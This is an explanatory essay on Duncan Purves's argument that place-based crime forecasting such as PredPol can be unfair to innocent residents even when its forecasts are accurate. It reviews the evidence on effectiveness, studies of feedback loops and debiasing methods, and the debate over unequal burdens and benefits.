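# Duncan Purves on fairness in predictive policing

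## Crime forecasting and the question Purves asks

Predictive policing uses data on past crimes to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved, so that police can direct their attention accordingly. Police departments in the United States began using it in about 2010, and much of the criticism since then has been that if the crime records reflect racist policing, the forecasts will too. In *Fairness in Algorithmic Policing* (2022), the philosopher Duncan Purves argues that crime forecasting can be unfair even when its data are unbiased and its forecasts accurate. He thinks it is unfair when it puts extra burdens on innocent residents and too many of the people it is meant to protect have refused it for good enough reasons.

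Purves worked on the question as part of a National Science Foundation project on the ethics of predictive policing. According to the University of Florida's *Dr. Purves Awarded NSF Grant to Study Ethics of Predictive Policing*, Florida, where he was an assistant professor, shared the three-year, $509,946 grant with California Polytechnic State University. The project promised, among other things, a set of best practices for police departments, so Purves is not writing to get the software abolished. Cal Poly's *Recent Funded Projects* dates the grant to 2019–2023 and lists related papers up to December 2025, the latest about a way to remove bias from patrol software.

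### How PredPol worked

Purves's main example is PredPol, a program that the Los Angeles Police Department began using in 2011. It is based on an idea from seismology. An earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks nearby for a while, and certain property crimes follow a similar pattern. In the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), the proceedings of an expert workshop, the law professor Andrew Ferguson explained that the same group may come back, or whatever made the place vulnerable may still be there.

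Four facts about each past crime went into the program: its type, location, date and time. Out came a map for each patrol shift, with boxes about 500 feet square marking the places at greatest risk. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, set out the calculation. For box *n* at time *t*, the expected rate of crime is

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

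where the sum runs over the earlier crimes in that box, at times tᵢ. The first term, μₙ, is the background rate, which is high if the box saw a lot of crime over the past year. Each earlier crime then adds a bump of height θω, which fades at a speed that ω fixes. Added up over all later time, one bump comes to θ, so θ is the average number of further crimes that a single crime directly sets off. Every morning at four the program re-estimated these quantities from the previous 365 days of records and ranked the boxes, and the top twenty in each police division went on the map. Officers with time to spare between calls drove to the boxes and used their own judgement about what to do there.

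The formula does not refer to race or to any individual, and Ferguson said the earthquake-inspired tool did not use arrest records. Its records did include crimes that police discovered themselves, along with those that residents reported, according to CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of evaluated programmes. That leaves some room for a feedback loop, in which police go to a place because of a forecast, they record more crime there, and those records raise the next forecast.

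The boxes also moved less than one might expect, given that the program renewed its forecast every shift. Mohler and colleagues found that in the Southwest Division, 97% of a given day's boxes appeared again the next day, and 62% were still on the map after thirty days. Any burdens of extra police attention therefore tend to keep falling on the people on the same few blocks.

The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) examined how much attention police gave PredPol's boxes when the department used the software only for vehicle theft and theft from vehicles. Using vehicle location data for January 2019, the reviewers counted 24,247 visits to 1,359 boxes. About 74% of the visits lasted less than a minute, which suggests officers were driving through or past. The busiest boxes tended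 to contain police stations or shopping areas. The reviewers concluded that the effect on the community seemed limited, though they could not use the data to link the boxes to particular kinds of enforcement, and a few places had very frequent visits.

### Places and people

PredPol does place-based forecasting, which ranks locations and times by their risk of crime. Person-based forecasting ranks individuals by their risk of offending or of becoming a victim. The best-known example is Chicago's Strategic Subject List, or "heat list", which began in 2012 and scored residents from 0 to 500. By 2016, according to the R Street Institute, a US think tank, more than 280,000 people had scores high enough to attract the police department's notice. In the list's first year, only three of Chicago's 405 homicide victims were on it, as John Hollywood of the research organisation RAND reported in the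 National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024), a shorter account of the same workshop.

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, used an algorithm to flag likely future offenders, some of them minors. Deputies then visited them and their families repeatedly, often at night. The R Street Institute reports that the office settled a federal civil-rights suit in 2024. It paid four residents $105,000, acknowledged that it had violated residents' constitutional rights, and agreed to end the programme permanently.

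Purves's argument is mainly about forecasts of where crime will happen. It is fairly easy to say what is wrong with police visiting someone at home because of a risk score. It is harder to say what is wrong with sending patrols to a high-risk block, because no one is accusing the people who live there of anything.

If most of the people on such blocks are Black, however, the forecasts have a disparate impact, meaning that they affect one group disproportionately, whether or not anyone intended it. A program can have a disparate impact without any information about race. Even a perfectly accurate program can have one if crime is more common in the neighbourhoods where one group lives. Calling an impact disparate does not settle whether it is wrong. In his unequal burdens argument, Purves tries to explain why it can be wrong even when the forecasts are accurate.

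### What Purves grants for the sake of argument

Purves gives the defenders of predictive policing a good deal at the outset:

- Legitimate states may use a police force to enforce laws that are worth enforcing. This sets aside the case for abolishing the police, which some of the fiercest critics of predictive policing accept.
- Departments use programs like PredPol in good faith, to send officers where the risk of crime is greatest.
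- Forecasting is not racial profiling in disguise.
- Harassment and abuse by officers stay out of the discussion, although Purves says plainly that they bear on whether predictive policing is permissible.

Purves does not need to believe that these assumptions hold in every city. An argument that relied on bad faith would fail wherever a department could show good faith. If forecasting can be unfair even when all the assumptions hold, a police chief cannot answer the charge by pointing to honest motives or well-behaved officers. A reader who rejects one of the assumptions has another objection to predictive policing, but does not answer Purves's.

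The concession about abuse is the hardest one to maintain. To explain why residents might reasonably refuse to consent to extra patrols, Purves appeals to the record of police violence against Black Americans. His argument therefore still relies on abuse as a reason for distrust, even if it never assumes that any particular officer will commit it.

### Whether forecasting reduces crime

To judge whether predictive policing works, Purves counts a policing strategy as effective, other things being equal, if it achieves the legitimate aims of policing better than the feasible alternatives. He takes those aims to be catching and deterring people who break laws worth enforcing. Predictive policing therefore has to be compared with other ways of assigning patrols, not with having no patrols, since a department without the software would still send its officers somewhere. The criminologist Jerry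 Ratcliffe made the same point at the National Academies workshop, noting that long before algorithms, sergeants sent extra officers to wherever seemed crime-prone. An accurate forecast does not make a strategy effective if the patrol that follows it achieves nothing.

Purves argues that forecasting could pass the test, starting from criminologists' finding in the late 1980s, confirmed since, that crime clusters in small places, down to particular blocks. Substantial evidence supports hot spots policing, which sends officers to such places without an algorithm. His evidence on forecasting itself is weaker. In Atlantic City, police used a method called risk terrain modelling, which looks for features of the landscape associated with crime, and concentrated on about 1% of the city's land. Crime in the city was 36% lower in 2017 than in 2016. This is a correlation across a single year, and the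 city government and civic groups were making security improvements in the same places, so even if the project caused the fall, the patrols cannot be credited with all of it. Purves also cites Levine and colleagues (2017), who found the New York Police Department's algorithm more than twice as accurate as human analysts at predicting crime, but he acknowledges that other studies found no difference.

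The trial by Mohler and colleagues bears most directly on PredPol. In three Los Angeles divisions, a crime analyst and the algorithm each drew up a set of boxes every day, and a random draw decided which set the officers received. The officers did not know there were two kinds of map. Over 510 days, the algorithm clearly forecast crime better than the analysts. In tests where officers never saw the predictions, in Los Angeles and the English county of Kent, it predicted between 1.4 and 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts did. Both methods predicted only a small share of crime. In the Southwest Division, 4.7% of crimes fell inside the algorithm's boxes and 2.1% inside the analyst's, while boxes placed at random would have contained about 1%.

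The effect on crime is less clear than the headline result. At average levels of patrol, the algorithm's maps were associated with 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, a fall of 7.4% from an estimated 58.17. That baseline is the estimate for a week with no directed patrol, although CrimeSolutions, which rates the programme "Promising" on the strength of this trial, describes the 7.4% as a gain over patrols that used the analysts' maps. Purves's test requires comparing the two kinds of map. Each minute of patrol was associated with 0.00098 fewer crimes under the algorithm's maps and 0.00047 fewer under the analysts' maps. The difference, 0.00051, is smaller than its standard error, roughly 0.00067 if the two estimates are independent. The trial therefore gives decent evidence that patrolling the algorithm's boxes reduced crime, but very little that it reduced crime more than patrolling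 the analysts' boxes did. George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, who co-wrote the study, also co-founded PredPol.

The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General tried to compare the hours officers spent in PredPol boxes with changes in vehicle crime, but found large discrepancies between two of the department's tracking systems. For the Devonshire area in 2018, one system recorded 3,877 hours and the other 901; for Harbor, the first recorded 9 hours and the second 373. The reviewers drew no conclusion about effectiveness. In Ytori Magazine (2021), Purves judged that "the evidence base is just not there" to confirm that such systems prevent crime better than human analysts.

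Later reviews have not changed that picture much. Youngsub Lee and colleagues, whose findings appear in both National Academies accounts, collected 161 studies of place-based forecasting. Only six were randomised field tests, and only three of those checked whether crime had simply moved elsewhere. Their results ranged from no effect to a moderate one, and they also differed in what they studied. One concerned traffic crashes, and another combined patrols and arrests with changes to the places themselves. The other 155 studies mostly measured how well an algorithm would have predicted crimes that had already happened.

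One of the six was Ratcliffe's experiment in Philadelphia, where a marked police car in the forecast area was associated with 31% less property crime and no difference in violent crime. Ratcliffe pointed out that the numbers were small. The 31% amounted to three crimes over three months in three patrolled areas. In Shreveport, Louisiana, a randomised trial of the police department's own statistical model found no significant effect on property crime.

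Purves argues that forecasting may be unfair even if it is effective, so none of this weakens his thesis. Weak evidence is more of a problem for his opponents, because anyone who justifies extra patrols by the crime they prevent has to show that the patrols do prevent crime, and more of it than the alternatives would.

### What has become of the software

Most of the early programmes have ended. Los Angeles ended its person-based programme, Operation LASER, in 2019 and stopped using PredPol in 2020. Chicago retired the heat list in 2019. In 2020, Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol began, became the first US city to ban predictive policing. PredPol's owners renamed it Geolitica, and a 2023 analysis of about 23,600 of its forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, found that they almost never matched reported crimes. SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, has since taken over its clients. According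 to the R Street Institute, SoundThinking now sells prediction as part of a larger set of products.

Police still use crime forecasting, though the brand names have gone. Ferguson told the National Academies workshop that predictive analytics are now common in everyday police systems. Jim Bueermann, a retired police chief, expected suppliers to build such tools into the case-management software that officers already use, so a department might acquire them without choosing to. Departments also tend to avoid the term "predictive policing", even for tools that fit the usual definitions. This makes it hard to say how many of them forecast crime today, and harder for residents to know that there is anything to accept or refuse.

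The law has gone furthest in restricting forecasts about people. According to the R Street Institute, the European Union's AI Act has since February 2025 banned systems that forecast criminal behaviour by profiling individuals. A ban in those terms would cover a list like Chicago's but not a program like PredPol, which ranks only places.

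## The view that the wrong lies in biased data and feedback loops

Most critics of place-based forecasting think the problem starts with biased crime records. If a department has spent years looking for crime mainly in Black neighbourhoods, its records will exaggerate crime there, and forecasts based on those records will keep sending officers back, creating a feedback loop. Purves calls this the self-fulfilling prophecy objection. If the objection is right, forecasting is ineffective because it sends patrols to the wrong places. It is also unfair, and Purves thinks all sides would agree, since nobody defends putting extra police in minority neighbourhoods when patrols elsewhere would prevent more crime.

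### The Oakland study

The best-known evidence comes from Kristian Lum and William Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016). They applied the algorithm published by PredPol's founders to 2010 police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. For comparison, they used public-health data and a simulated population to estimate where people actually used drugs. The algorithm would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods. When they simulated patrols finding more drug crime there and added it to the records, the forecasts moved away from the estimated pattern of drug use, and officers kept returning to the same places.

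The Markup (2021) notes that the study did not use any forecasts PredPol had actually made. Critics added that police did not use PredPol for drug crime. In The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race*, Lum and Isaac replied that they chose drugs because health surveys offer an independent measure of the crime, which is harder to find for theft or violence. They argued that police records of any crime reflect policing strategy and relations between police and residents, as well as crime itself. They also cited the writer Cathy O'Neil's account of police in Kent, who used PredPol to forecast nuisance crimes, over which officers have a lot of discretion.

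The study is good evidence of what the algorithm does with skewed records, but it cannot show how skewed the records of car theft are. This matters because Los Angeles used PredPol to forecast car crime.

### How accurate records can start a loop

A loop can also start from accurate records. The law professor Bernard Harcourt called this a "ratchet effect" in 2006. He compared policing to sampling and argued that if police pay more attention to a group that offends more, that group's share of arrests will exceed its share of offences.

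Suppose one of two districts really has two-thirds of a city's crime, and the department sends it two-thirds of the patrols. It has twice as much crime as the other district and twice as many officers to find it, so it produces four times as many arrests, or 80% of the total. If the department then assigns patrols in proportion to arrests, the ratio of arrests becomes eight to one, and the district's share rises to 89%. The records overstate the district's share of crime by more each time, even though no one has acted out of prejudice.

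Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, used an urn model to work out where such a process ends. The urn holds red and black balls, one colour for each of two districts, in proportion to past crime records. Each day someone draws a ball at random and puts it back, and a police officer goes to the district of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

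Now suppose the districts have equal crime, but the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones. The officer visits the red district on 60% of days and so, on average, finds 60% of the new crimes there. The new records have the same split as the old ones, so the officer can't learn from them that the districts have equal crime, however long the patrols continue. By chance, each run of the model settles on a slightly different split, but the average stays at 60–40, and only about 2% of runs end with the red district at half or below.

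A small real difference in crime leads to a more extreme difference in patrols. If a visit to one district turns up a crime 10% of the time and a visit to the other 11%, a department that matched patrols to crime would send about 52% of them to the second, but in the model all the patrols eventually go there. When patrols are evenly split, the second district supplies 52.4% of new records. Once it has 52.4% of patrols, it supplies 54.8%, and its share keeps rising.

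This can take a very long time, however. If each district starts with 50 records and no record expires, the city must record roughly 7,000 more crimes before the second district's share reaches even 60%. The drift is faster when the gap is wider and old records expire, as they do in PredPol. Ensign and colleagues added expiry to the model and applied it to two areas of Oakland, using estimates of daily drug use. The area with more estimated drug use should have received 56.7% of patrols, but it ended up with all of them in simulations covering 1,000 days.

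They also proposed a correction. When the officer finds a crime, someone draws a second ball, and the new record counts only if the two balls differ in colour. A district that gets 90% of patrols loses 90% of the records those patrols generate, while the other district loses 10%. If crime is equal, both then add records at the same rate, because 90% × 10% equals 10% × 90%, and the urn moves towards an even split. A department could filter its data this way without altering the forecasting software. In simulations of PredPol, the filtered forecasts were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct rates. The filter also discards 82% of the crimes that officers find in the 90–10 case, so the program never receives them.

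### Purves's reply

Purves points out that some forecasting programs do not use arrest data. He quotes PredPol's co-founder Jeffrey Brantingham and colleagues, who say that most place-based programs rely on data about crimes that the public usually reports, such as robbery, burglary and assault. If these reports create a feedback loop, it leads police back to places where residents have called for help. Residents can be prejudiced about whom they report, but Purves doubts that this matters for car theft. The thief is usually gone by the time the owner notices, so the thief's race cannot affect whether the owner calls the police.

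He adds that a program that learns from residents' crime reports might instead underestimate crime in Black neighbourhoods and send too few patrols. In a Cato Institute survey, 78% of White Americans said they would definitely report a violent crime they witnessed, compared with 54% of Black Americans and 57% of Hispanic Americans. Some residents of poor neighbourhoods expect harassment from the police, or fear that the offender will find out who called. Purves concludes that the self-fulfilling prophecy objection is inconclusive, though not necessarily false, because critics rest it on a factual claim that is hard to establish for any particular program.

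Part of the disagreement is about the word "biased". Purves calls data biased if they reflect racist policing practices rather than the actual rate of crime. According to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*, Lum was interested in statistical bias, and unequal reporting is a clear case of that. It may also be bias in Purves's sense, since if people stop calling the police because officers have harassed them, the gaps in the records result from racist policing too.

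Officers also influence which reports become records. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) gives the example of Kensington, where police tended to reject reports from white working-class residents, while people in racially mixed communities were less willing to report crime. Purves is right that such distortions are hard to measure. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) offers a way to find areas whose reporting differs from that of similar areas, but the method does not measure how much crime is missing from the data.

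### Whether residents' reports stop the loop

Residents report crime whether or not an officer is nearby, so their reports keep moving the forecast back towards the true rates. When reports and police discoveries have equal weight, the formula that Ensign and colleagues derived gives the 11% district 53.6% of patrols, slightly more than its proportionate share of 52.4%. For the two Oakland areas, it gives the busier one about 60% instead of 56.7%. The feedback loop still skews patrols but no longer runs away. However, when they simulated PredPol itself, it seemed to remain prone to runaway feedback even with many reported crimes. They also assumed that reports match the true crime rates, and they warn that their correction might fail otherwise.

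In *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022) scattered simulated crimes at random over a grid of 1,600 cells and ran PredPol's algorithm on them. Each crime had about a 30% chance of being recorded, and a higher chance where the algorithm sent police. A feedback loop was visible by the tenth simulated day. The grid later separated into heavily policed cells and neglected ones, although crime was equally likely in all of them.

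Chapman and colleagues blame the algorithm, which rests on the theory that one crime sets off others nearby. Their other tests suggest that the records matter more. When patrols generated no records, the algorithm correctly treated the crime as random, and when patrols added only a few, the cells did not separate. This helps Purves because it suggests the danger depends on how much police presence changes the records. Police presence probably has little effect on records of car theft, since owners report the loss anyway, but it greatly affects records of drug possession. PredPol's records included some crimes that police discovered themselves, so the reply reduces the worry about that program without removing it.

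Feedback does not always direct the extra policing to Black neighbourhoods. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) used Baltimore crime records to compare PredPol with two versions of hot spots mapping, one based on the past month's records and one on the past year's. They ran each method for 300 simulated days in eight set-ups, varying the number of officers, the types of crime and whether residents' reports counted. Feedback affected all three methods. When the records covered all crimes, patrols mostly drifted towards White neighbourhoods. When they covered only aggravated assaults, PredPol's patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods. Black neighbourhoods still had more police on average in most of the simulations.

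PredPol had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods' average share of police in five of the eight set-ups. But its patrols became less evenly spread across neighbourhoods in all eight, compared with six for the one-month method and three for the one-year method. So a city that replaced PredPol with ordinary hot spots policing would still have feedback, and its policing might be less fair at first, though the bias might grow more slowly.

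The Baltimore simulation applied one reporting rate to every neighbourhood, so it did not address the problem Purves raised. Nil-Jana Akpinar, Maria De-Arteaga and Alexandra Chouldechova (2021) studied that problem using simulated crime in Bogotá. According to Semsar and colleagues' summary, two forecasting models both predicted fewer hot spots in districts where victims reported less, regardless of the actual crime rate. This supports Purves's suggestion that forecasts can be too low where people distrust the police. Switching from arrests to victims' reports may therefore lead to too little protection instead of too much policing.

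In a field study, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) compared arrests in Los Angeles on days when officers used the algorithm's maps with arrests on days when they used the analysts' maps, and found no significant racial difference. Semsar and colleagues object that this comparison does not show where police concentrate after the algorithm has been in use for a long time. It also would not detect a bias that the algorithm and the analysts shared.

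By 2023 Purves was describing the risk more broadly. In Northwestern Engineering's *Ethical Framework Aims to Reduce Bias in Data-Driven Policing*, he said that relying only on crime data, especially arrest data, can lead to feedback loops with a disparate impact on minority communities, even if no one collected the data in a racially biased way. This makes victims' reports look like a weaker solution, though it isn't a reversal, since he had discussed Harcourt's ratchet in 2022. He also mentioned that some companies refuse to forecast nuisance crimes such as loitering and drug possession. That seems a sensible place to start, because records of those crimes depend heavily on where officers are.

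### Three measures of fairness

If the wrong lies in the data, the remedy is to correct the data or the program, and developers need a way to tell whether that worked. A forecast is calibrated if crime actually occurs equally often in places with the same risk score, whichever group lives there. It has equal error rates if false alarms and missed crimes are as common for one group as for another. It meets demographic parity if each group's share of patrols matches its share of the population.

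These measures conflict when crime rates differ. Suppose two racial groups live in separate districts with equal populations and 100 blocks each. A program labels blocks high-risk, with a 50% chance of crime, or low-risk, with a 5% chance, and those figures hold in both districts. The first district has 60 high-risk blocks and the second has 20. The forecast is calibrated, but if police patrol every high-risk block, they patrol 30 of the first district's 68 crime-free blocks (44%) and only 10 of the second's 86 (12%). The first district also gets three-quarters of the patrols. To close either gap, the department would have to skip high-risk blocks in the first district or patrol low-risk ones in the second. Even a perfect forecast would fail demographic parity here, because the first district has more crime.

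Purves and four colleagues developed a method for reducing racial bias in patrol software. *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (Einarsson, Oestmo and colleagues, 2024) treats demographic parity as a suitable measure because critics of such software usually complain in those terms. The method does not aim for exact parity. An earlier method by George Mohler and others matched patrols to population, but it made the forecasts less accurate and reduced the amount of crime patrols could prevent.

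### Removing inputs that correlate with race

Einarsson and colleagues worked on ResourceRouter, a patrol program sold by SoundThinking. It uses about 150 inputs, including past crime, the weather and features of the landscape. Their method has five steps:

1. Train the program on all its inputs and measure how much each one contributes to the forecasts.
2. Measure how closely each input correlates with the racial or ethnic make-up of an area.
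3. Remove inputs that correlate strongly with race but contribute little, in case they become important later.
4. Remove any other input whose combination of contribution and correlation exceeds a set threshold.
5. Retrain the program and repeat the fourth step until no input exceeds the threshold, accuracy has fallen by more than 10%, or five rounds have passed.

They tested the method on crime models from four unnamed police agencies in different regions of the United States. The inputs they removed most often were the poverty rate, the share of rented homes and median household income. They measured accuracy by how often the program gave a higher risk to a place and shift with a crime than to one without. Removing inputs mostly changed this figure by less than one percentage point. For larceny in one city, it went from 91.1% to 90.7% after five rounds of removals. The largest drop was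 for robbery in another city, from 90.7% to 86.1%, and that came from a single run.

Two of the authors, Simen Oestmo and Lester Wollman, work for SoundThinking. The team also added census inputs to the version that police use, so that the method would have more to remove. The program stayed accurate without these inputs, but that is less impressive if the police version never needed some of them.

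It matters more whether the change would send patrols to different places. Einarsson and colleagues tested accuracy but did not report the racial make-up of the places that would be patrolled before and after the change. They acknowledge that the remaining inputs may carry the same information as the ones they removed, in which case the program could still send officers to the same places. That would explain why accuracy stayed stable, but stable accuracy doesn't prove it, since two equally accurate programs can rank different blocks highest. Comparing the program's maps from before and after the change would show whether the patrols would move.

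The method also doesn't stop feedback, because a program can still learn from records that its own patrols generate. The authors say that developers could combine it with the filter that Ensign and colleagues proposed. ResourceRouter already limits patrols with a 15-minute timer for each visit and a temporary block on boxes that officers have just visited, and these limits may do more to spread police attention.

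Developers need data on race to work out which inputs to remove, so a rule against using such data would prevent them from applying the method. The authors also think developers should keep some inputs that correlate with race. If crime really is concentrated where one ethnic group lives, they argue, it would be a mistake to drop crime data for that reason alone, and forecasts based on that data would not be discriminatory in any obvious way. Those forecasts could still be unfair to the people who live there, according to Purves's 2022 argument.

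## Unequal burdens on innocent residents, and the defence that they benefit most

Some critics of predictive policing seem to accept that an accurate forecast would be fair. The law professor Andrew Selbst described the harm as having more police in a neighbourhood "unfairly maligned as having more crime". On that view, the extra police are unfair because the forecast exaggerates crime in nonwhite areas, so correcting the forecast would remove the unfairness. Purves disagrees, because innocent residents would still have to live with the extra police. Selbst may hold a similar view, since Purves also quotes him as saying that the most "accurate" decision may not be the fairest one for the people it affects.

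### From racial profiling to patrol maps

Purves starts from a familiar objection to racial profiling. The simplest defence of profiling is that if one racial group commits certain crimes at a higher rate, police will prevent more crime by investigating its members more often. Opponents can accept the statistics and still object, using what Purves calls the unequal burdens argument:

1. If police use race to help decide which drivers to stop, innocent Black drivers bear much more of the cost of law enforcement than other innocent drivers.
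2. Justice requires innocent people to share that cost roughly equally, regardless of race, even if an unequal split would prevent the most crime.
3. Racial profiling is therefore unjust, even if it reduces crime more than the alternatives would.

Place-based forecasting need not use race, but Purves argues that it can have the same result:

1. Police pay more attention to areas that a program ranks as high-risk, so people there are more likely to have contact with them.
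2. More contact exposes innocent people to a greater risk of harm.
3. Where the high-risk areas are mostly Black, this risk falls disproportionately on innocent Black residents.
4. Justice requires innocent people to share the cost of law enforcement roughly equally, regardless of race, even if an unequal split would prevent the most crime.
5. In such places, forecasting is therefore unfair, even if it is accurate and effective.

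The harms Purves describes include mistaken stops, searches, arrests and convictions. People under heavy police attention may also lose some of their liberty and dignity, and feel less free to express themselves. In the worst case, an officer kills an innocent person after mistaking them for an armed suspect. Purves cites an estimate that police are 3.5 times as likely to shoot a Black American as a White American. He also describes indirect harms. A criminal record makes it harder to find work, which strains ties with family and neighbours, and in 2017 Black Americans made up 12% of the US population but 33% of incarcerated people.

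The argument does not assume that officers are racist, since an unprejudiced officer can still stop the wrong person and has more chances to do so on a block that gets more patrols. Whether the third premise is true depends on the city. It fits most of Semsar and colleagues' Baltimore simulations, but if a city's high-risk blocks were mostly White, Black residents would not have this complaint.

The fourth premise is the most controversial, because some philosophers think that fairness is a matter of accuracy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, Benjamin Eva holds that it would be unfair to treat two groups as equally risky if one is in fact riskier. The entry gives airport screening as a counterexample. Everyone's bags are scanned, although some passengers pose more risk than others, and singling out the riskier ones might seem less fair. The example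 supports Purves up to a point, but scanning a bag barely inconveniences a passenger, and an airport can scan them all. A police department can't patrol every block, and if it spreads its officers evenly, some people may suffer crimes that it could have prevented.

Purves's comparison with racial profiling also depends on profiling being wrong at least partly because of who bears the burden. If profiling is instead wrong because it judges people by their race, a program that ranks city blocks may not be wrong in the same way. The Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen thinks philosophers have yet to give a fully satisfactory account of what makes profiling wrong.

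### Whether directed patrols burden innocent people

Researchers can test the second premise, at least in part. Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020), in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, describe a twelve-month experiment with the Pittsburgh police. They divided each of the city's six police zones into halves with similar amounts of violent crime. Officers received the forecast hot spots for one half of each zone one week and for the other half the next. The researchers withheld the remaining hot spots as a comparison. At any one time, the programme covered 36 squares, each 500 feet across, which made up 0.5% of the city. Each square got about 35 minutes of patrol a day on average.

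The patrolled hot spots had 24 (25.3%) fewer serious violent crimes and 25 (39.7%) fewer non-white victims than the comparison hot spots. Police analysts counted four arrests across more than 24,000 patrols, including the half-hour after each one. Two were for minor drug offences and two followed emergency calls about domestic disturbances.

So police can direct patrols to high-risk places without making many arrests there. But Pittsburgh's policy told officers to talk to residents and avoid zero-tolerance enforcement, and Fitzpatrick and colleagues warn that aggressive policing could do substantial harm. They also say further studies would have to rule out other harms from more frequent contact with police.

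Half of the hot spots in the experiment were "chronic", with the most violent crime over the past year, and half were "temporary", where a neural network forecast a flare-up. Over the year, the temporary hot spots covered 9.0% of the city and the chronic ones 1.8%. But patrols were associated with 19 fewer violent crimes in the chronic hot spots and five fewer in the temporary ones. A department that accepted Purves's fourth premise might therefore have to give up some crime prevention to spread patrols more fairly.

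*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018), the Los Angeles field study that found no significant racial difference in arrests, also reported the number of arrests inside the boxes. After adjusting for the number of days, the study found 169 arrests in the analysts' boxes and 326 in the algorithm's, although total arrests in each division did not differ significantly. In the Southwest Division, arrests of Black people inside the boxes rose from 71 to 158, while arrests of White people stayed at six.

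Brantingham and colleagues point out that the algorithm's boxes also contained more crime. In two divisions, the number of arrests per reported crime was no higher in the algorithm's boxes than in the analysts' boxes, and in the third it was lower. This is some evidence that officers were not quicker to arrest people in the algorithm's boxes. It does not answer the unequal burdens argument, which is about how much policing residents bear, however much crime there is around them. However, places with more crime might have had more arrests even without the extra patrols, so we cannot tell from this comparison how many arrests the maps caused.

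In the working paper *Algorithmic Policing*, the economist Ranae Jabri (2023) avoided this problem by comparing PredPol boxes chosen in the same way before and after police stopped receiving them. In November 2019, an unnamed US jurisdiction of more than a million people added two kinds of burglary to the crimes that PredPol used to choose its boxes. The software kept calculating boxes from the old list of crimes, but officers no longer saw those boxes.

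Serious property and violent crime was roughly 30% lower in the boxes when police received them, with no sign that it had moved nearby. Arrests for serious violence fell among White people but not among Black people, though this racial difference was clear only when Jabri included the surrounding boxes. Jabri found weaker evidence that police recorded more traffic incidents in the boxes and made more traffic arrests of Black people. Jabri had no data on where officers went.

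The result for violence supports Purves less than it might seem to, because a fall in White arrests widens the racial gap without adding to the burden on Black residents. The traffic result is closer to his concern, because officers have a lot of discretion over which drivers to stop, but the evidence for it is weaker.

All three studies measured arrests, which are a small part of what worries Purves. Brantingham and colleagues report that Los Angeles police have about 1.5 million contacts with the public each year, of which about 24,000, or 1.6%, are arrests. Arrest counts leave out innocent people who are searched and let go, and they include people who did commit a crime. A better test would count the stops and searches that turned up nothing, by block and by race, with and without the forecasts. For now, the second premise is plausible where officers use forecasts as a reason to stop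 people. It is weaker where they mostly drive past, as they seem to have done in Los Angeles in 2019.

### The unequal benefits objection

Even if directed patrols burden residents, the same residents may gain more than they lose. Risse and Zeckhauser (2004) defended profiling in principle on this ground in *Racial Profiling*, arguing that an unequal burden is not undue if the group that bears it is better off overall, counting its share of the resulting public good. The philosopher David Boonin added that Black Americans may be in this position. They are victims of crime more often than other Americans, so on average they gain more when crime falls. In 2015, 52.3% of the homicide victims whose race appeared in FBI records were Black, compared with 13.3% of the population. Boonin asks why it would be unfair for a practice to burden Black Americans more if it also benefits them more.

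The defence that residents benefit most is stronger for place-based forecasting than for profiling. If police stop Black drivers on a motorway, they may catch someone whose next victim would have lived in another town, so the innocent drivers they stop may gain nothing. Patrols on a high-risk block mainly prevent crime on that block, so the residents who see more of the police are also less likely to be burgled. The Pittsburgh experiment is consistent with this, since the patrolled places themselves had fewer non-white victims. If a department moved patrols elsewhere to equalise the burdens, the people it was trying to treat fairly could lose the most.

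The objection depends on the patrols working. According to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, crime fell by 8% and 9% in the two zones where Atlanta's police tried PredPol in 2013, and rose in the zones without it, but more rigorous tests have tended to find smaller effects. Jabri found a larger effect, but did not compare PredPol's boxes with those human analysts would have chosen. The extra benefit of using forecasts could therefore be much smaller than 30%.

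A group can also gain overall while some of its innocent members lose. Suppose that patrols in a neighbourhood of 1,000 innocent people prevent 20 robberies a year but lead to 30 mistaken stops, and that everyone considers a robbery as bad as five stops. The patrols then prevent harm equivalent to 100 stops, far more than the 30 they cause. If everyone faces the same risks, each resident can expect to avoid harm equivalent to 0.1 stops a year and suffer 0.03 stops, so it is hard to see who could complain.

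Suppose all 30 stops fall on 100 young men. Each can expect 0.3 stops, three times what he gains from the fall in robberies. The total for the neighbourhood is the same, but the young men bear the burden of making other people safer. They may gain more than this if robbers target them more often, but we can't tell from the total whether they do.

Purves answers that even large benefits may not count in favour of the patrols if residents have refused them for good enough reasons. His answer does not rely on this gap between the group and the individual.

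### Two accounts centred on individuals

The gap matters more to Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*. She interprets the right to be treated as an individual as a claim to a fair distribution of the burdens and benefits of the rule of law. Police and courts may use statistics, but they must be able to justify their procedures to each person, and they can't impose extra costs on innocent people because others like them have broken the law. She sets three conditions for using a characteristic to predict crime:

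- People must be able to control whether they have the characteristic.
- The authorities must be open about using it, so that people can criticise the practice or try to change it.
- If using it imposes extra burdens that people cannot avoid, the benefits to those same people must outweigh them.

The third condition allows a trade-off between burdens and benefits, as Risse and Zeckhauser do, but both must go to the same person. In the example above, a gain to the neighbourhood would not be enough, because the young men lose.

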